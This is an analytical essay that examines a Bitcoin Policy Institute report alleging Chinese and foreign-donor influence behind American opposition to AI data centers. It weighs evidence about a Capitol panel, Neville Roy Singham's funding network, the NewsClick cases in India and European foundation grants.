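### The panel of April 29, 2026

Lyman opens his report with a 75-minute public discussion that Sanders hosted in the US Capitol on April 29, 2026. The topic was "the existential threat of AI", the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end humanity's control over its future. Two of the four speakers were Chinese scholars, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, was also on the panel.

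The event drew criticism at once. *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind AI Data Center Pushback in the U.S* (Robertson, 2026) quotes Sanders calling AI "a runaway train with no brakes" and Treasury Secretary Bessent, Lyman's former boss, complaining that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI." Lyman told WIRED the event was "such an obvious psyop" (psychological operation).

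According to Masley, the panel covered existential risk, unemployment and Sanders's idea for an international AI treaty modeled on Cold War nuclear agreements. It wasn't about data centers. Lyman quotes Xue describing the AI race between the United States and China as "an inaccurate narrative" and arguing for "safe zones" where the two countries could cooperate on safety. He quotes nothing Zeng said there. He nevertheless writes that the two men were there to advise the United States "on slowing its own AI buildout". Cooperation on safety could conceivably lead to limits on construction, but Xue's quoted remarks don't propose any.

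Both men have official connections. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs an expert committee on AI governance at China's science ministry and is a counsellor, or adviser, to the State Council, China's cabinet. Lyman calls them "two officials tied to the Chinese government". Xue is more accurately described as an adviser, and Lyman cites no government office held by Zeng, but an American audience had good reason to want to know about these posts.

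The report barely covers their standing outside China, which is just as relevant. Masley lists some of it. Zeng served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and warned the Security Council about existential risk at its first session on AI, in 2023. He also advised on the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers. Xue earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and is dean of Schwarzman College, which hosts an international scholarship program at Tsinghua. In 2024 he co-wrote a paper in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

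Chan argued in WIRED that people like this are the natural choice. He said the Chinese experts worth hearing on AI will nearly always be in contact with the government, because academics there often advise on policy. American and Chinese officials and experts have held similar high-level discussions on other global problems, such as climate change. One of the speakers, Xue, is a nonresident fellow at Brookings, where Chan works. But Chan's argument doesn't depend on trusting him, because organizers who excluded every Chinese scholar with government ties would have struggled to find anyone whose views mattered in Beijing.

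Lyman would presumably reply that Zeng and Xue are more than ordinary academics, and he has collected their appearances in state media to show it. In 2022 Zeng wrote an op-ed for China Daily calling for "a community with a shared future for mankind powered by AI", a phrase that borrows one of Xi Jinping's slogans. Global Times has published him or covered his views on AI at least four times since 2023. China Daily and Global Times featured Xue at least six times in 2024 and 2025.

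The op-ed is the most telling of these, because in it Zeng uses official language as his own. The number of appearances means less because, as Masley points out, the state owns or the party supervises all major Chinese media, so a well-known Chinese academic who talks to the press at home will appear in them. Lyman also writes that the two had spent years repeating Beijing's line on "exactly the same set of US policy debates" as the moratorium. But the pieces he describes are about AI governance and American controls on chip exports, and none discusses whether to build data centers in the United States.

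Lyman puts the most emphasis on Xue's CGTN interview about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, but he gets the timing wrong. He dates the interview to February 20, 2025, and says it took place "less than three months before" the panel, then later in the report says two months. The panel took place on April 29, 2026, fourteen months after the interview. Lyman seems to have miscounted by a year, and the shorter gap makes it look as though Xue tried out a message on Chinese television and brought it straight to Washington.

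Lyman writes that Xue called the export controls "counterproductive", but he also says the word comes from CGTN's summary of the interview. He writes that Xue expressed the same position at the Capitol, but quotes nothing to support this. In any case, Sanders's bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which Xue is unlikely to have asked for.

### How Zeng and Xue came to be invited

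Lyman describes the panel as "the culmination of an influence campaign" running through all three of his channels. For that to be true, the campaign must have had some role in the event, such as someone from a state outlet, a Singham group or a foundation suggesting the speakers or persuading Sanders to hold the discussion. The report contains no evidence about how Sanders chose or invited either man. Lyman writes only that the panel happening at all "is itself telling", which assumes the connection he needs to show.

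A more ordinary explanation is that Sanders wanted to discuss a treaty. Tegmark had been pushing for one for some time, and an AI treaty on the Cold War model would need China's agreement, so an organizer would naturally look for Chinese experts on AI governance. This is also a guess about how the invitations came about, but it fits the panel's subject and doesn't assume that a campaign about electricity prices led to a discussion of human extinction.

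The order of events also makes "culmination" an odd word. Sanders had called for a moratorium in December 2025 and introduced his bill five weeks before Zeng and Xue spoke in the Capitol, so their remarks there came too late to influence either decision. The planning behind the event remains unclear, and Sanders's office didn't answer the Washington Free Beacon's request for comment about it. Lyman told WIRED that he started looking into foreign influence only after the panel, and he published 19 days later, which left little time to investigate the planning.

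## The nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham

Many of the groups that Neville Roy Singham funds are American organizations, so unlike China's Beijing-based state outlets, they can hold rallies and visit congressional offices. In the Bitcoin Policy Institute report, Lyman calls them the "most operationally significant" foreign-aligned actor inside the United States. His evidence is stronger here than for state media because reporters had already traced much of Singham's money. However, most of their findings concern China, and none concern data centers.

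### Singham and his money

Singham, the son of a leftist academic, founded Thoughtworks, a software consultancy in Chicago. In 2017 he married Jodie Evans, who had managed Jerry Brown's 1992 presidential campaign and later helped found CodePink to protest the coming war in Iraq. He sold Thoughtworks six months after the wedding. *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's interactive companion to its two reports, identifies the buyer as the private equity firm Apax Partners and gives the reported price as $785 million. BPI also describes Singham as a former consultant to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

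Singham said he wanted to give away most of his fortune in his lifetime. In August 2023 The New York Times published an investigation into where the money went, *A Global Web of Chinese Propaganda Leads to a U.S. Tech Mogul* (2023), by Hvistendahl, Fahrenthold and colleagues. The reporters used tax and corporate filings, internal documents and interviews with more than two dozen former employees of groups linked to Singham. Lyman relies heavily on their findings.

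Hvistendahl and colleagues found that the money passed through four nonprofits whose listed addresses were mailboxes at UPS stores in Illinois, Wisconsin and New York. None of the four listed Singham as a donor or board member in its public filings. "I do not control them," he told the reporters. But Evans ran the largest one, and its bylaws allowed Singham to fire her and the rest of the board. Former Thoughtworks employees founded the other three.

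The arrangement hid the donor, at least until some of the recipients named him, so Lyman's remark that "none of this is hidden" is too generous to Singham. Tricontinental's director, Vijay Prashad, named Singham on Twitter in 2021, and The People's Forum followed that December with a statement calling him "a Marxist comrade". The funding was public knowledge by the time Lyman wrote, but largely because journalists had uncovered it.

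Hvistendahl and colleagues found that the groups had cross-posted articles and shared one another's content hundreds of times, that many shared staff and offices, and that they interviewed one another's representatives without disclosing the connection. There are also signs that Singham's money came with expectations. A former reporter at New Frame, a South African news site he funded, said an editor had cut criticism of Chinese labor practices from a story about mining. Another editor resigned in 2022, saying the site's coverage of China and Russia was soft because of a directive from outside. New Frame's former top editor denied that it had a pro-China slant.

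Lyman puts the total at about $278 million. The figure comes from a Fox News Digital review of tax filings, which found that three entities controlled by Singham gave that much to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. The Times's figure of at least $275 million is close, but it covers donations to the nonprofits that finance the network.

Four of Fox's six recipients publish or campaign under their own names:

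- The People's Forum, which runs an event space in Manhattan
- Tricontinental, the research institute
- BreakThrough News, a media outlet
- CodePink

The other two, the Justice and Education Fund and the People's Support Foundation, are among the mailbox nonprofits, which pass money on. Some of it goes abroad. The People's Support Foundation sent $5.6 million to groups in South Africa, and Delhi Police told a court that the Justice and Education Fund had sent about $3.2 million to NewsClick, an Indian news site. Some of the $278 million was therefore probably never spent in the United States, so the total is not a reliable measure of spending on American public opinion, let alone on data centers. BPI doesn't estimate how much the groups spent on the data center issue.

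CodePink received little of the $278 million, about half of one percent if the Times and Fox figures are comparable. The Times traced more than $1.4 million to CodePink from two groups linked to Singham, about a quarter of its donations since 2017. (Lyman changes this to a quarter of its budget.) One of the two groups was a charity that Goldman Sachs clients can donate through. Singham had used it before, so the reporters had reason to suspect that the money was his, but they inferred that part of the total. The amount matters because CodePink is the only one of these groups that Lyman quotes on data centers.

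### Does Beijing direct the network?

People often conflate three claims about these groups: that Singham funds them, that their views match Beijing's, and that Beijing directs or funds them. The evidence for the first is very good. Singham acknowledged giving money through intermediaries that fit the description of the mailbox nonprofits, and several recipients have confirmed he was the source.

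The evidence of shared views is also good, at least on China itself. Evans used to criticize the Chinese government, and in 2015 she called on it to stop the "brutal repression" of women who defended human rights. By 2021 she was defending the mass detention of Uyghurs. Asked in a video chat whether she had anything negative to say about China, she answered, "I can't, for the life of me, think of anything," and then complained about its phone payment apps. CodePink now takes a similar line. The change came around the time of the marriage and the first donations, which suggests that Singham influenced CodePink. The timing is weaker evidence about who, if anyone, was influencing Singham.

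*NYT reveals that a tech mogul likes China* (2023), from the American media watchdog FAIR, accused the Times of painting Singham and his groups as "shady agents of Chinese propaganda". FAIR has a point that liking a government is different from working for it. A rich man may pay for publications that share his opinions, and many do, but the Times reporters had found more than shared opinions.

Singham shares an office in Shanghai with Maku Group, a media company whose stated goal is to "tell China's story well", a common phrase for foreign propaganda. In 2021 Maku and Tricontinental agreed to work with a Shanghai university to tell that story in Chinese and English. One outlet in the network co-produced a YouTube show that the city's propaganda department partly financed. In July 2023 Singham attended a Communist Party workshop on promoting the party abroad, and a photograph shows him taking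 notes.

In 2019 Singham started a consulting business with Chinese partners who co-owned a media company with the government of Tongren, a small city in southwestern China. Organizations in his network have since published at least a dozen items about peasants in the area, according to Hvistendahl and colleagues. Editorial interest seems unlikely to explain this coverage.

All this is cooperation with Chinese official bodies, well beyond mere agreement, but it isn't evidence that Beijing pays for the network. The largest payment the reporters found between Singham's nonprofits and a Chinese company was nearly $1.8 million, from one of the mailbox nonprofits to Maku. The only official Chinese money the reporters describe is the propaganda department's contribution to the YouTube show, a joint production.

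Beijing also might not need to give Singham orders, because he might well do what it wants without being asked. Hvistendahl and colleagues report that he has long admired Maoism and that he was saying the world could learn from China's approach to government a decade before he moved there. Lyman notes that the FBI first investigated Singham in 1974, over ties to groups it considered hostile to the United States. Singham was then about 20, so the investigation suggests that he held radical views long before he had a fortune or an office in Shanghai, though Lyman presumably means it to look sinister.

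However, the absence of a documented instruction doesn't clear Singham, because an informal request wouldn't appear in a tax filing and he could hear what the party wants at the party workshops he attends. The Times wrote that he "works closely with the Chinese government media machine" but did not say that he takes orders from it.

Singham denies that he does. "I am solely guided by my beliefs, which are my long-held personal views," he wrote to them. Prashad said Tricontinental had never received money or instructions from any government or political party. Evans wouldn't answer questions about her husband's funding, but said CodePink had never taken money from a government and that she had always followed her own values.

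### The NewsClick case

Lyman relies on a criminal case in India for evidence of the missing payment. He cites a charge sheet in which the Delhi Police named the Chinese government as the "ultimate paymaster" behind Singham's network. In the conclusion, he writes that Singham's payments in India "were judicially identified as flowing from the Chinese government." This is wrong, because a charge sheet sets out police accusations for a court to consider, and Lyman doesn't cite any judge who has accepted this one.

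NewsClick is a Delhi news site known for covering progressive movements. The journalist Prabir Purkayastha founded it in 2009. The Indian authorities have brought several cases against it that are easy to confuse. *‘You Don’t Commit Yourself To Either Hope Or Despair’* (Sharma, 2026) sets out when each began.

| Case | Opened | Accusation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi Police, financial crimes | August 2020 | Cheating and breach of trust over a foreign investment | High Court quashed it in May 2026; the police were preparing an appeal in November |
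| Enforcement Directorate | September 2020 | Laundering the proceeds | High Court quashed it in May 2026; the agency has appealed to the Supreme Court |
| Delhi Police, anti-terrorism law | August 2023 | Acting for the Chinese state | Charge sheet filed in 2024; no verdict found |
| Central Bureau of Investigation | October 2023 | Breaking the rules on foreign contributions | Investigation still open in July 2025 |

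The charge sheet Lyman cites comes from the anti-terrorism case. It is nearly 8,000 pages long and relies mainly on emails among Purkayastha, Singham and others, according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. The police alleged that NewsClick had received 1.15 billion rupees from abroad, and that money from China had helped sustain the 2020 Delhi riots and a wave of farmers' protests. Newslaundry's *Delhi cops file chargesheet against NewsClick in UAPA case* (2024) reports that NewsClick's head of human resources, whom the police had arrested along with Purkayastha, agreed to testify for the prosecution. NewsClick denies the accusations.

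Purkayastha spent 225 days in jail before his release in May 2024, after India's Supreme Court ruled that the police had arrested him unlawfully. The ruling was procedural and didn't settle whether the accusations were true. PEN International's *Prabir PURKAYASTHA*, a profile covering events up to July 2025, describes him as still on trial at the end of the year. In June 2026, NewsClick still referred to "various other proceedings" against it.

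Lyman presents the police case and the Times investigation as though each confirmed the other. They aren't fully independent, because the police opened the anti-terrorism case in the same month that the Times published its story, and Sharma writes that the allegations of Chinese links stemmed from that story. The emails may be separate evidence, but no court has ruled on what they prove. The Times reporters also wrote that the Indian authorities had raided NewsClick earlier, during a crackdown on the press, accusing it of ties to the Chinese government "but offering no proof".

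On May 29, 2026, eleven days after BPI published its report, the Delhi High Court quashed the two cases from 2020. The ruling doesn't cover the charge sheet Lyman cites, but it does deal with Singham. Newsreel Asia's *Newsclick FIR a ‘Gross Abuse’ of Legal Process, Delhi High Court Says* (2026) gives the fullest account. In 2018 a company registered in Delaware paid $1.5 million for 7.69 percent of NewsClick's shares. Investigators claimed that NewsClick had inflated the price to get around a 26 percent limit on foreign ownership of digital news. The judge, Neena Bansal Krishna, found that the limit didn't exist until 2019.

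The Enforcement Directorate, India's financial crimes agency, also argued that Purkayastha, Singham and Jason Pfetcher had conspired to bring the money into India disguised as an investment. The judge rejected this because the agency hadn't explained what was unlawful about their aim, as the National Herald's *No evidence of cheating or criminal breach of trust in NewsClick case* reports. About a year and a half of investigation had produced no incriminating evidence on the record. An early version of the police report had quoted India's central bank as saying that the investment broke no foreign exchange rules, but the version the police filed in court left out the bank's reply.

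The government may still win on appeal. Enforcement Directorate officials complained that the judge had asked whether they had proved their allegations, when at that stage she should have asked only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a crime. They also said that false statements to the authorities about the source of the money could count as cheating, according to The Pioneer's *ED challenges HC order in NewsClick PMLA case* (2026). On November 6 the Supreme Court gave NewsClick four weeks to respond. The New Indian Express's *SC seeks NewsClick, Purkayastha reply on ED's plea against quashing PMLA case* (2026) reports that one of the judges said the appeal did not inspire confidence.

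Even if the agency won, Lyman's claim would remain unproven. The 2020 cases concern how money moved from the United States to NewsClick, and a court could find that Singham broke Indian law without determining where he got the money. It may have come from the sale of his company for $785 million. Only the anti-terrorism case directly concerns the Chinese government's role.

### What the groups published about AI

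Lyman cites five publications to support his claim that the network has opposed American AI for nearly five years:

| Date | Publisher | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Tricontinental | *Big Tech and the Current Challenges Facing the Class Struggle* | Chip restrictions |
| April 2023 | Tricontinental, with the campaign group No Cold War | *You Are Reading This Thanks to Semiconductors* | Chip exports |
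| January 27, 2026 | CodePink | *The War Intervention: AI, Data Centers, and the Environment* | Data centers |
| March 27, 2026 | Tricontinental | *Breaking the Stranglehold* | Chip exports |
| March 27, 2026 | Peoples Dispatch, a news site in the network | *Kill Chain* | Military AI |

One of the five is about data centers, and it came out less than four months before Lyman's report. The "nearly five years" figure applies only to Tricontinental's writing on chips. CodePink also made the video about the Utah project that Fox News used, and the network may well have produced other items that Lyman missed. Lyman's first report cites nothing from Liberation News, the newspaper of the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), the small party that campaigned in Prince George's County.

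Tricontinental's essays on chips are good evidence that it shares Beijing's views. The 2023 newsletter opens by quoting a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who accused the United States of abusing export controls to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony". But opposing export controls is a different cause from opposing data centers, and the two conflict in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which would also limit chip exports. If Tricontinental was trying to shape that bill, it failed on export controls, the subject it cared about most.

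The Peoples Dispatch article criticizes the use of AI in the war on Iran, including Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military targeting and analysis system. An antiwar publication would have reason to write about that without encouragement from Beijing.

CodePink's article fits the allegation much better. It names two Meta data centers, one in Louisiana and one in Wyoming, and presents the fight against such projects as part of resisting "the new Cold War on China". Residents worried about water or noise would be unlikely to describe their opposition that way. In 2023, long before the dispute over data centers, Brian Hioe, an editor at the progressive Taiwanese site New Bloom, told the Times that groups in the network were "capitalizing on very legitimate concerns" to push a pro-authoritarian message.

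Lyman also tries to trace the phrase about a new Cold War to Beijing, noting that it appeared in an August 2023 article by Xinhua, China's state news agency. By his own account, however, the article was amplifying an earlier letter from two American antiwar groups, CodePink and the ANSWER Coalition.

### Two articles on one day

Lyman takes the two articles that Tricontinental and Peoples Dispatch published on March 27, 2026 as a likely sign of coordination. The shared date is weaker evidence the more often the outlets publish, and he doesn't say how often they do.

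If Peoples Dispatch ran one article about AI every week, on a random weekday, any weekday release from Tricontinental would have a one in five chance of landing on the same day. Lyman cites three Tricontinental publications, so the chance of at least one match would be 1 − (4/5)³, or about 49 percent. With only one AI article a month, it would be about 14 percent. These rates are invented, but they show that a single match could easily be a coincidence. Lyman could have made a better case by showing that the outlets' dates matched more often than their publishing schedules would predict.

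The content of the two articles doesn't support his claim either. Coordinated articles would presumably carry the same message, but these make different arguments about different subjects, and neither is about data centers.

It is also unclear why Lyman needs to infer coordination from a shared date. The Times had already shown, with much better evidence, that groups in the network coordinate, which is unsurprising for outlets with the same funder. Lyman needs evidence that somebody in the Chinese government was involved, and a shared date doesn't provide it.

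### Dates and readers

CodePink published its article seven weeks after the coalition letter reached Congress and long after the first local fights, so it was joining a popular cause, as activist groups often do. The timing is consistent with the amplification Lyman described on Blockspace, but it doesn't show whether CodePink persuaded anyone who wasn't already opposed.

There is little evidence of how many people saw this material. Lyman gives no readership figures for the CodePink article or the other four publications. Hvistendahl and colleagues reported in 2023 that the network's YouTube videos had drawn millions of views, but that total covered videos on every subject. They also found that Chinese state media accounts had retweeted people and organizations in the network at least 122 times in the three and a half years from February 2020, or about three times a month.

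## European foundation grants and the national moratorium bill

The largest sum in Lyman's first report is the $2 billion from six foreign-tied charities, about seven times what he attributes to Singham. In the Bitcoin Policy Institute report, he writes that "a significant portion of that money now flows directly" into the organizations driving the campaign against data centers. Sen. Tom Cotton later repeated both the sum and the claim in a letter to the Justice Department. Most of the grants are on the public record, so the portion can be estimated.

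### Where the $2 billion comes from

Lyman took the figure from Americans for Public Trust, a nonprofit that tracks foreign money in American politics. The group calls itself nonpartisan, though its publications on these donors are about left-leaning causes, many of which it calls "radical". Its researchers added up grants listed in annual reports, tax documents and the charities' databases.

Americans for Public Trust published two totals. The first, in October 2025, was "just shy of $2 billion" from five charities, according to Fox News, and Wyss was not among the donors. *Over $2.65 Billion in Foreign Money Influencing U.S. Politics* (2026) added Wyss's two organizations and raised the estimate for one of the original five. Lyman's "more than $2 billion" from six charities understates the total for all six, which is $2.65 billion. He seems to have combined the donors from the second publication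 with the round number from the first.

Oak and Wyss account for a little over half of the $2.65 billion. Most of the rest came from two British charities funded with hedge fund money: Christopher Hohn's Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) and the Quadrature Climate Foundation. The Danish KR Foundation and the Laudes Foundation, which belongs to the family that owns the clothing chain C&A, gave much less.

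The money went mainly to climate work. *Written Testimony of Americans for Public Trust* (Sutherland, 2026), given to the House Ways and Means Committee, lists the top recipients of money from the five charities other than Wyss's. The top three were ClimateWorks, a climate charity, with about $349 million; Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which passes donors' money on to other groups, with about $204 million; and Energy Foundation China, with about $87 million. Energy Foundation China is legally an American charity but works on China's energy system, so the total includes money that was never meant to change anything in the United States.

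The total also depends on how widely the researchers search. Columbia Gorge News reported that Americans for Public Trust has since built a database covering 523 groups and more than $5 billion in foreign spending.

### Published grants and dark money

Hansjörg Wyss made his fortune from Synthes, a medical device maker he sold to Johnson & Johnson for nearly $20 billion. He is a Swiss citizen but has lived in Wilson, Wyoming, for decades, according to Masley. Sutherland cites a biography by Wyss's sister, who wrote that one of his goals is to "(re)interpret the American Constitution in the light of progressive politics". Federal law bars foreign nationals from giving to candidates but lets them fund nonprofits that try to change policy.

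Wyss does this through two organizations. The Wyss Foundation is a 501(c)(3) that publishes its grants by year, with each recipient and amount. Its partner, the Berger Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4) that works through "advocacy, grassroots organizing, and lobbying", according to the Wyss Foundation's *Innovative, lasting solutions*.

Berger's money is harder to trace. Berger has given about $278 million to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, another 501(c)(4), which spends heavily on Democratic causes and state ballot campaigns. That is about 41 percent of the money Americans for Public Trust attributes to Wyss. Tax filings show these grants, but the Sixteen Thirty Fund also takes money from other donors, so outsiders can't tell which donors' money funded which of its grants.

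The term "dark money" fits that second step well, but not the Wyss Foundation's published grants or most of Oak's giving, which researchers could look up in Oak's own records. However, Oak sends large sums through intermediaries, including more than $108 million to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, and that money becomes harder to trace once they pass it on.

The Sixteen Thirty Fund is the most opaque part of the funding Lyman describes, but he cites no payment from it to a group fighting data centers, which weakens his argument. The donors disclosed the grants he does connect to the coalition letter. His proposal that Congress require nonprofits to disclose foreign funding for policy work would still be useful, because it might show whether the less visible money went to data center campaigns.

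Lyman also suggests that the foundations may indirectly support local protests. In December 2025 and January 2026, two American nonprofits, the AI Now Institute and MediaJustice, published guides for people opposing data centers. He writes that the guides suit "exactly the kind of" local groups that the Climate and Clean Energy Equity Fund supports. That fund is a project of the New Venture Fund, a large nonprofit that has received money from Wyss and other foreign donors. Lyman doesn't name a local group that both received the money and used either guide.

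More than half of the Wyss Foundation's money at the New Venture Fund was for a South American project. Americans for Public Trust counts almost $94 million in grants from the foundation to the fund. The yearly lists on the foundation's *2023 Grants* page mark $51.5 million of its New Venture Fund grants between 2018 and 2023 for the Andes Amazon Fund.

### How large is the "significant portion"?

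The best test of Lyman's phrase is a smaller study that he also cites. Around the start of April 2026, the American Energy Institute reported that 12 American organizations opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. The institute has its own interest in data centers, because it promotes fossil fuels and many new data centers will run on gas. DeSmog's *American Energy Institute (AEI)* traces it to the Texas Natural Gas Foundation, which former state legislator Jason Isaac founded in 2015 and renamed in 2023.

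The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* lists the grants by donor and recipient. It names 11 groups, all of which signed the coalition letter. Their grants total about $39.3 million, so the twelfth group can't have received much. The table compares those grants with each donor's total in the February study by Americans for Public Trust.

| Donor | All grants to US groups | Grants to the 11 signatories | Share |
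|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Foundation | $753.4 million | $18.4 million | 2.4% |
| Wyss's two organizations | $673.6 million | $14.0 million | 2.1% |
| Hohn and CIFF | $638.2 million | $0.2 million | 0.03% |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | $532.5 million | $3.2 million | 0.6% |
| KR Foundation | $36.4 million | $3.5 million | 9.6% |
| Laudes Foundation | $19.2 million | None listed | 0% |
| **Total** | **$2,653 million** | **$39.3 million** | **1.5%** |

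Against the $2 billion in Lyman's report, $39 million is about 2 percent. Against the full $2.65 billion, it is about 1.5 percent.

These percentages are rough because one study totals what certain donors gave to hundreds of groups, while the other totals what certain groups received. Neither total covers a single fixed period. The amounts also differ between versions. Wyss's giving to Indivisible, a progressive group that organizes protests, is $6,455,000 in Sutherland's February testimony and $7,455,000 in the Free Beacon's figures, which run to March.

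The $39 million figure is almost certainly too high as an estimate of spending against data centers. It covers everything these groups received from the donors, for any purpose. Masley checked the institute's sources and found that most of the donations were spread over ten years or longer, so much of the money arrived before the data center boom.

It could also be too low because it leaves out money that reached opponents through intermediaries such as the Sixteen Thirty Fund. But for even a tenth of the $2.65 billion to have reached groups opposing data centers, they would have had to receive another $226 million by other routes. That is nearly six times what the institute found, and Lyman doesn't show that they received it.

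The word "now" is also a problem, because Hohn's foundation, which accounts for almost a quarter of the $2.65 billion, announced in October 2025 that it would stop funding American groups. That was two months before the coalition letter and seven months before Lyman's report.

Lyman could reasonably reply that a small share of a donor's giving may matter a great deal to the group receiving it. Oak gave $7.5 million to the climate group 350.org and nearly $6.4 million to the Global Alliance for Incinerator Alternatives. A grant for one purpose can also help with another, since it pays for staff and offices and frees up other money. The European grants therefore probably helped the opposition a little. How much depends on the groups' budgets and what their American donors would have paid for anyway, and Lyman gives figures for neither.

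Some of the recipients have joined local fights over data centers. In the Washington Examiner's *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China* (2026), Isaac describes Indivisible and the Sierra Club mobilizing public meetings and protests against a proposed data center in Indianapolis. He calls the opposition a "coordinated national effort". Two national groups campaigning against the same project is an ordinary kind of coordination, and Isaac doesn't identify any foreign grant that paid for it.

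Masley points out that the study doesn't allege any Chinese involvement. Many readers probably assumed it did. A Center Square article about the study, which dozens of local papers carried, opened with warnings about communist China, and the Free Beacon filed its own story under China.

The $39 million soon came up in a local dispute as well. In *Some Claim Foreign 'Dark Money' Is Funding Anti-Data Center Sentiment Across U.S*, Jean (2026) reported from Cheyenne, Wyoming, where residents were petitioning for a moratorium. Betsey Hale, who runs the business development group Cheyenne LEADS, found the opposition suspicious after nearly 20 years without complaints. She also couldn't find any organization behind a full-page newspaper ad signed "Citizens of Wyoming". Matt Micheli, a former chairman of the state Republican Party, looked for an explanation and found the institute's study.

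Heather Madrid, who was collecting signatures for the petition, called the idea of foreign influence there "ridiculous" and said she wanted to know which data centers were coming before the deals were done. Cale Case, a Republican state senator, thought Cheyenne LEADS was trying to "deflect some heat". Nothing in the article links the petition or the anonymous ad to a foreign donor, though it is fair to be curious about the ad. Wyss, the study's best-known foreign donor, is a longtime Wyoming resident, so he is an odd example of outside interference in the state.

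### The grant to Americans for Financial Reform

Lyman calls one grant the "cleanest single chain in the public record". The Wyss Foundation gave $1,255,000 to Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for tighter rules on banks and investors. Americans for Financial Reform signed the coalition letter, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill followed.

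The Wyss Foundation did make the grant, but Lyman probably has the year wrong. He places it in the foundation's "2024 grants list", but the foundation lists it under 2023. Kindora, a grants database, labels other amounts from the foundation's 2023 list as 2024, so the difference may come from how years are numbered in tax filings. If the foundation's date is right, it made the grant at least 23 months before the letter. It had given the same group $1,272,000 the year before, so the $1,255,000 looks like a routine renewal.

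The Wyss Foundation's list doesn't give the purpose of any grant. Its *Grant in the Spotlight* explains a separate $630,000 grant, describing work on "financial fairness and economic justice" without mentioning data centers. A spokesperson told Fox News that the foundation's grants to the organizations Lyman named "were for completely unrelated issues". The foundation had also told the Washington Free Beacon that it "was not involved" in the letter.

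A donor accused of secretly funding a campaign would probably deny it, so these statements don't prove much on their own. But the grant's date and the only purpose the foundation has published both support them. In 2023, a foundation that wanted to stop data centers would have had little reason to choose a group known for its work on banking.

However, the Education Fund has since taken up the subject and done more than sign a letter, which Lyman could have cited to support his argument. The AI Now Institute credits the fund as one of three creators of a database of data center developers, and publishes guides to the industry for organizers and residents alongside the database. If Wyss's money was general support, some of it may have helped pay for this work, even if the foundation didn't intend that. If he restricted it to financial policy, it would have helped only indirectly.

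The rest of the chain is weaker. Americans for Financial Reform was one of more than 230 signatories, and Lyman has no evidence that its signature influenced Sanders. The $1,255,000 was also only about half of one percent of the $243 million the foundation spent in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Wyss Foundation*. If this is the clearest chain, the others must be fairly weak.

### Oak and the Belt and Road

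Lyman links one of the donors, the Oak Foundation, to China through its grants for "greening" the Belt and Road Initiative, which he describes as "direct policy and financial ties to the People's Republic of China". He relies on a 2019 investigation by Capital Research Center, which reported that Oak had supported work on the initiative by ClimateWorks, the World Wide Fund for Nature and the Global Environmental Institute. The institute is a Beijing-based nonprofit that works with the Chinese government and has trained officials. Lyman adds that Kristian Parker, who directs Oak's environmental program and is the founder's son, sits on the board of ClimateWorks.

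Masley objects that the influence was meant to run from the foundation to China. China's government financed more coal power in developing countries during the 2010s than any other government, so a foundation worried about the climate had an obvious reason to try to change what Chinese banks and ministries paid for. ClimateWorks' report found that Belt and Road countries could produce two-thirds of the world's emissions by 2050 if their growth remained carbon-intensive. Anyone hoping to persuade Beijing would also need partners there who could talk to the government.

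This explains the grants much better than Lyman's insinuation does. Masley also suggests that the campaign may have worked, because Xi announced in 2021 that China would stop building coal plants abroad. That is possible, but the order of events doesn't prove it, just as it doesn't prove that a foreign-funded letter led to an American bill. China may have had financial or diplomatic reasons to stop.

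The sums were also modest. The grant to ClimateWorks was $1 million, while Oak's environmental program gave out $65 million in 2019. Even if the grants had earned Oak some goodwill in Beijing, Lyman would need evidence that a Chinese official then asked Oak for something involving American data centers.

Someone looking for Chinese connections would more naturally have chosen CIFF. Americans for Public Trust reports that CIFF's chief executive belongs to an organization that senior Chinese leaders oversee, received a Friendship Award from a Communist Party official, and holds a position in a coalition for green development along the Belt and Road. In a letter about the five charities in the October study, the Nebraska Attorney General's Office singled out CIFF, not Oak, for "documented ties to the Chinese Communist Party."

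Climate diplomacy could explain much of this too. CIFF's ties also lend little support to the allegation about data centers, because the only money from Hohn or CIFF in the Free Beacon's breakdown is $200,000 to Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for disruptive protests.

### The coalition letter and the 107 days

The letter to Congress called the data center industry "one of the biggest environmental and societal threats of our generation". Lyman writes that the letter's demands "track closely" with Section 3 of S. 4214, but he doesn't set the two texts side by side.

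The letter and the bill make the same central demand, a national halt to construction, but the letter was about new data centers in general, while Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez aimed their bill at those for AI. Sanders justified the pause mainly by the speed of the technology. According to The Daily Wire's *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure*, he said the pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up". The bill also deals with chip exports, which Lyman's report doesn't mention.

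A close match between Section 3 and the coalition's letter would be unsurprising. People write to Congress hoping that a member will introduce what they ask for, and a sympathetic senator may well borrow their wording. A match would be evidence that the coalition influenced the bill, but not of who influenced the coalition.

Lyman also argues that the 107-day gap between the letter and the bill is typical of organized advocacy. Testing that would require comparing how soon bills follow letters from well-funded coalitions with how soon they follow letters from looser groups of citizens. Lyman offers no such comparison, and Masley thinks three and a half months is a long time.

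The 107 days between the letter and the bill also overstate how long Sanders took to respond. He called for a moratorium in December 2025, at most 23 days after the letter, and presumably spent the remaining three months drafting the bill and finding support. The quick response makes it more plausible that the letter prompted him, although he may already have held the view and found the letter a convenient occasion to announce it.

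Food & Water Watch organized the letter, so nobody needs to infer coordination from the timing. American business groups and unions routinely coordinate advocacy too. Lyman needs to show that foreign donors or governments had a part in the letter.

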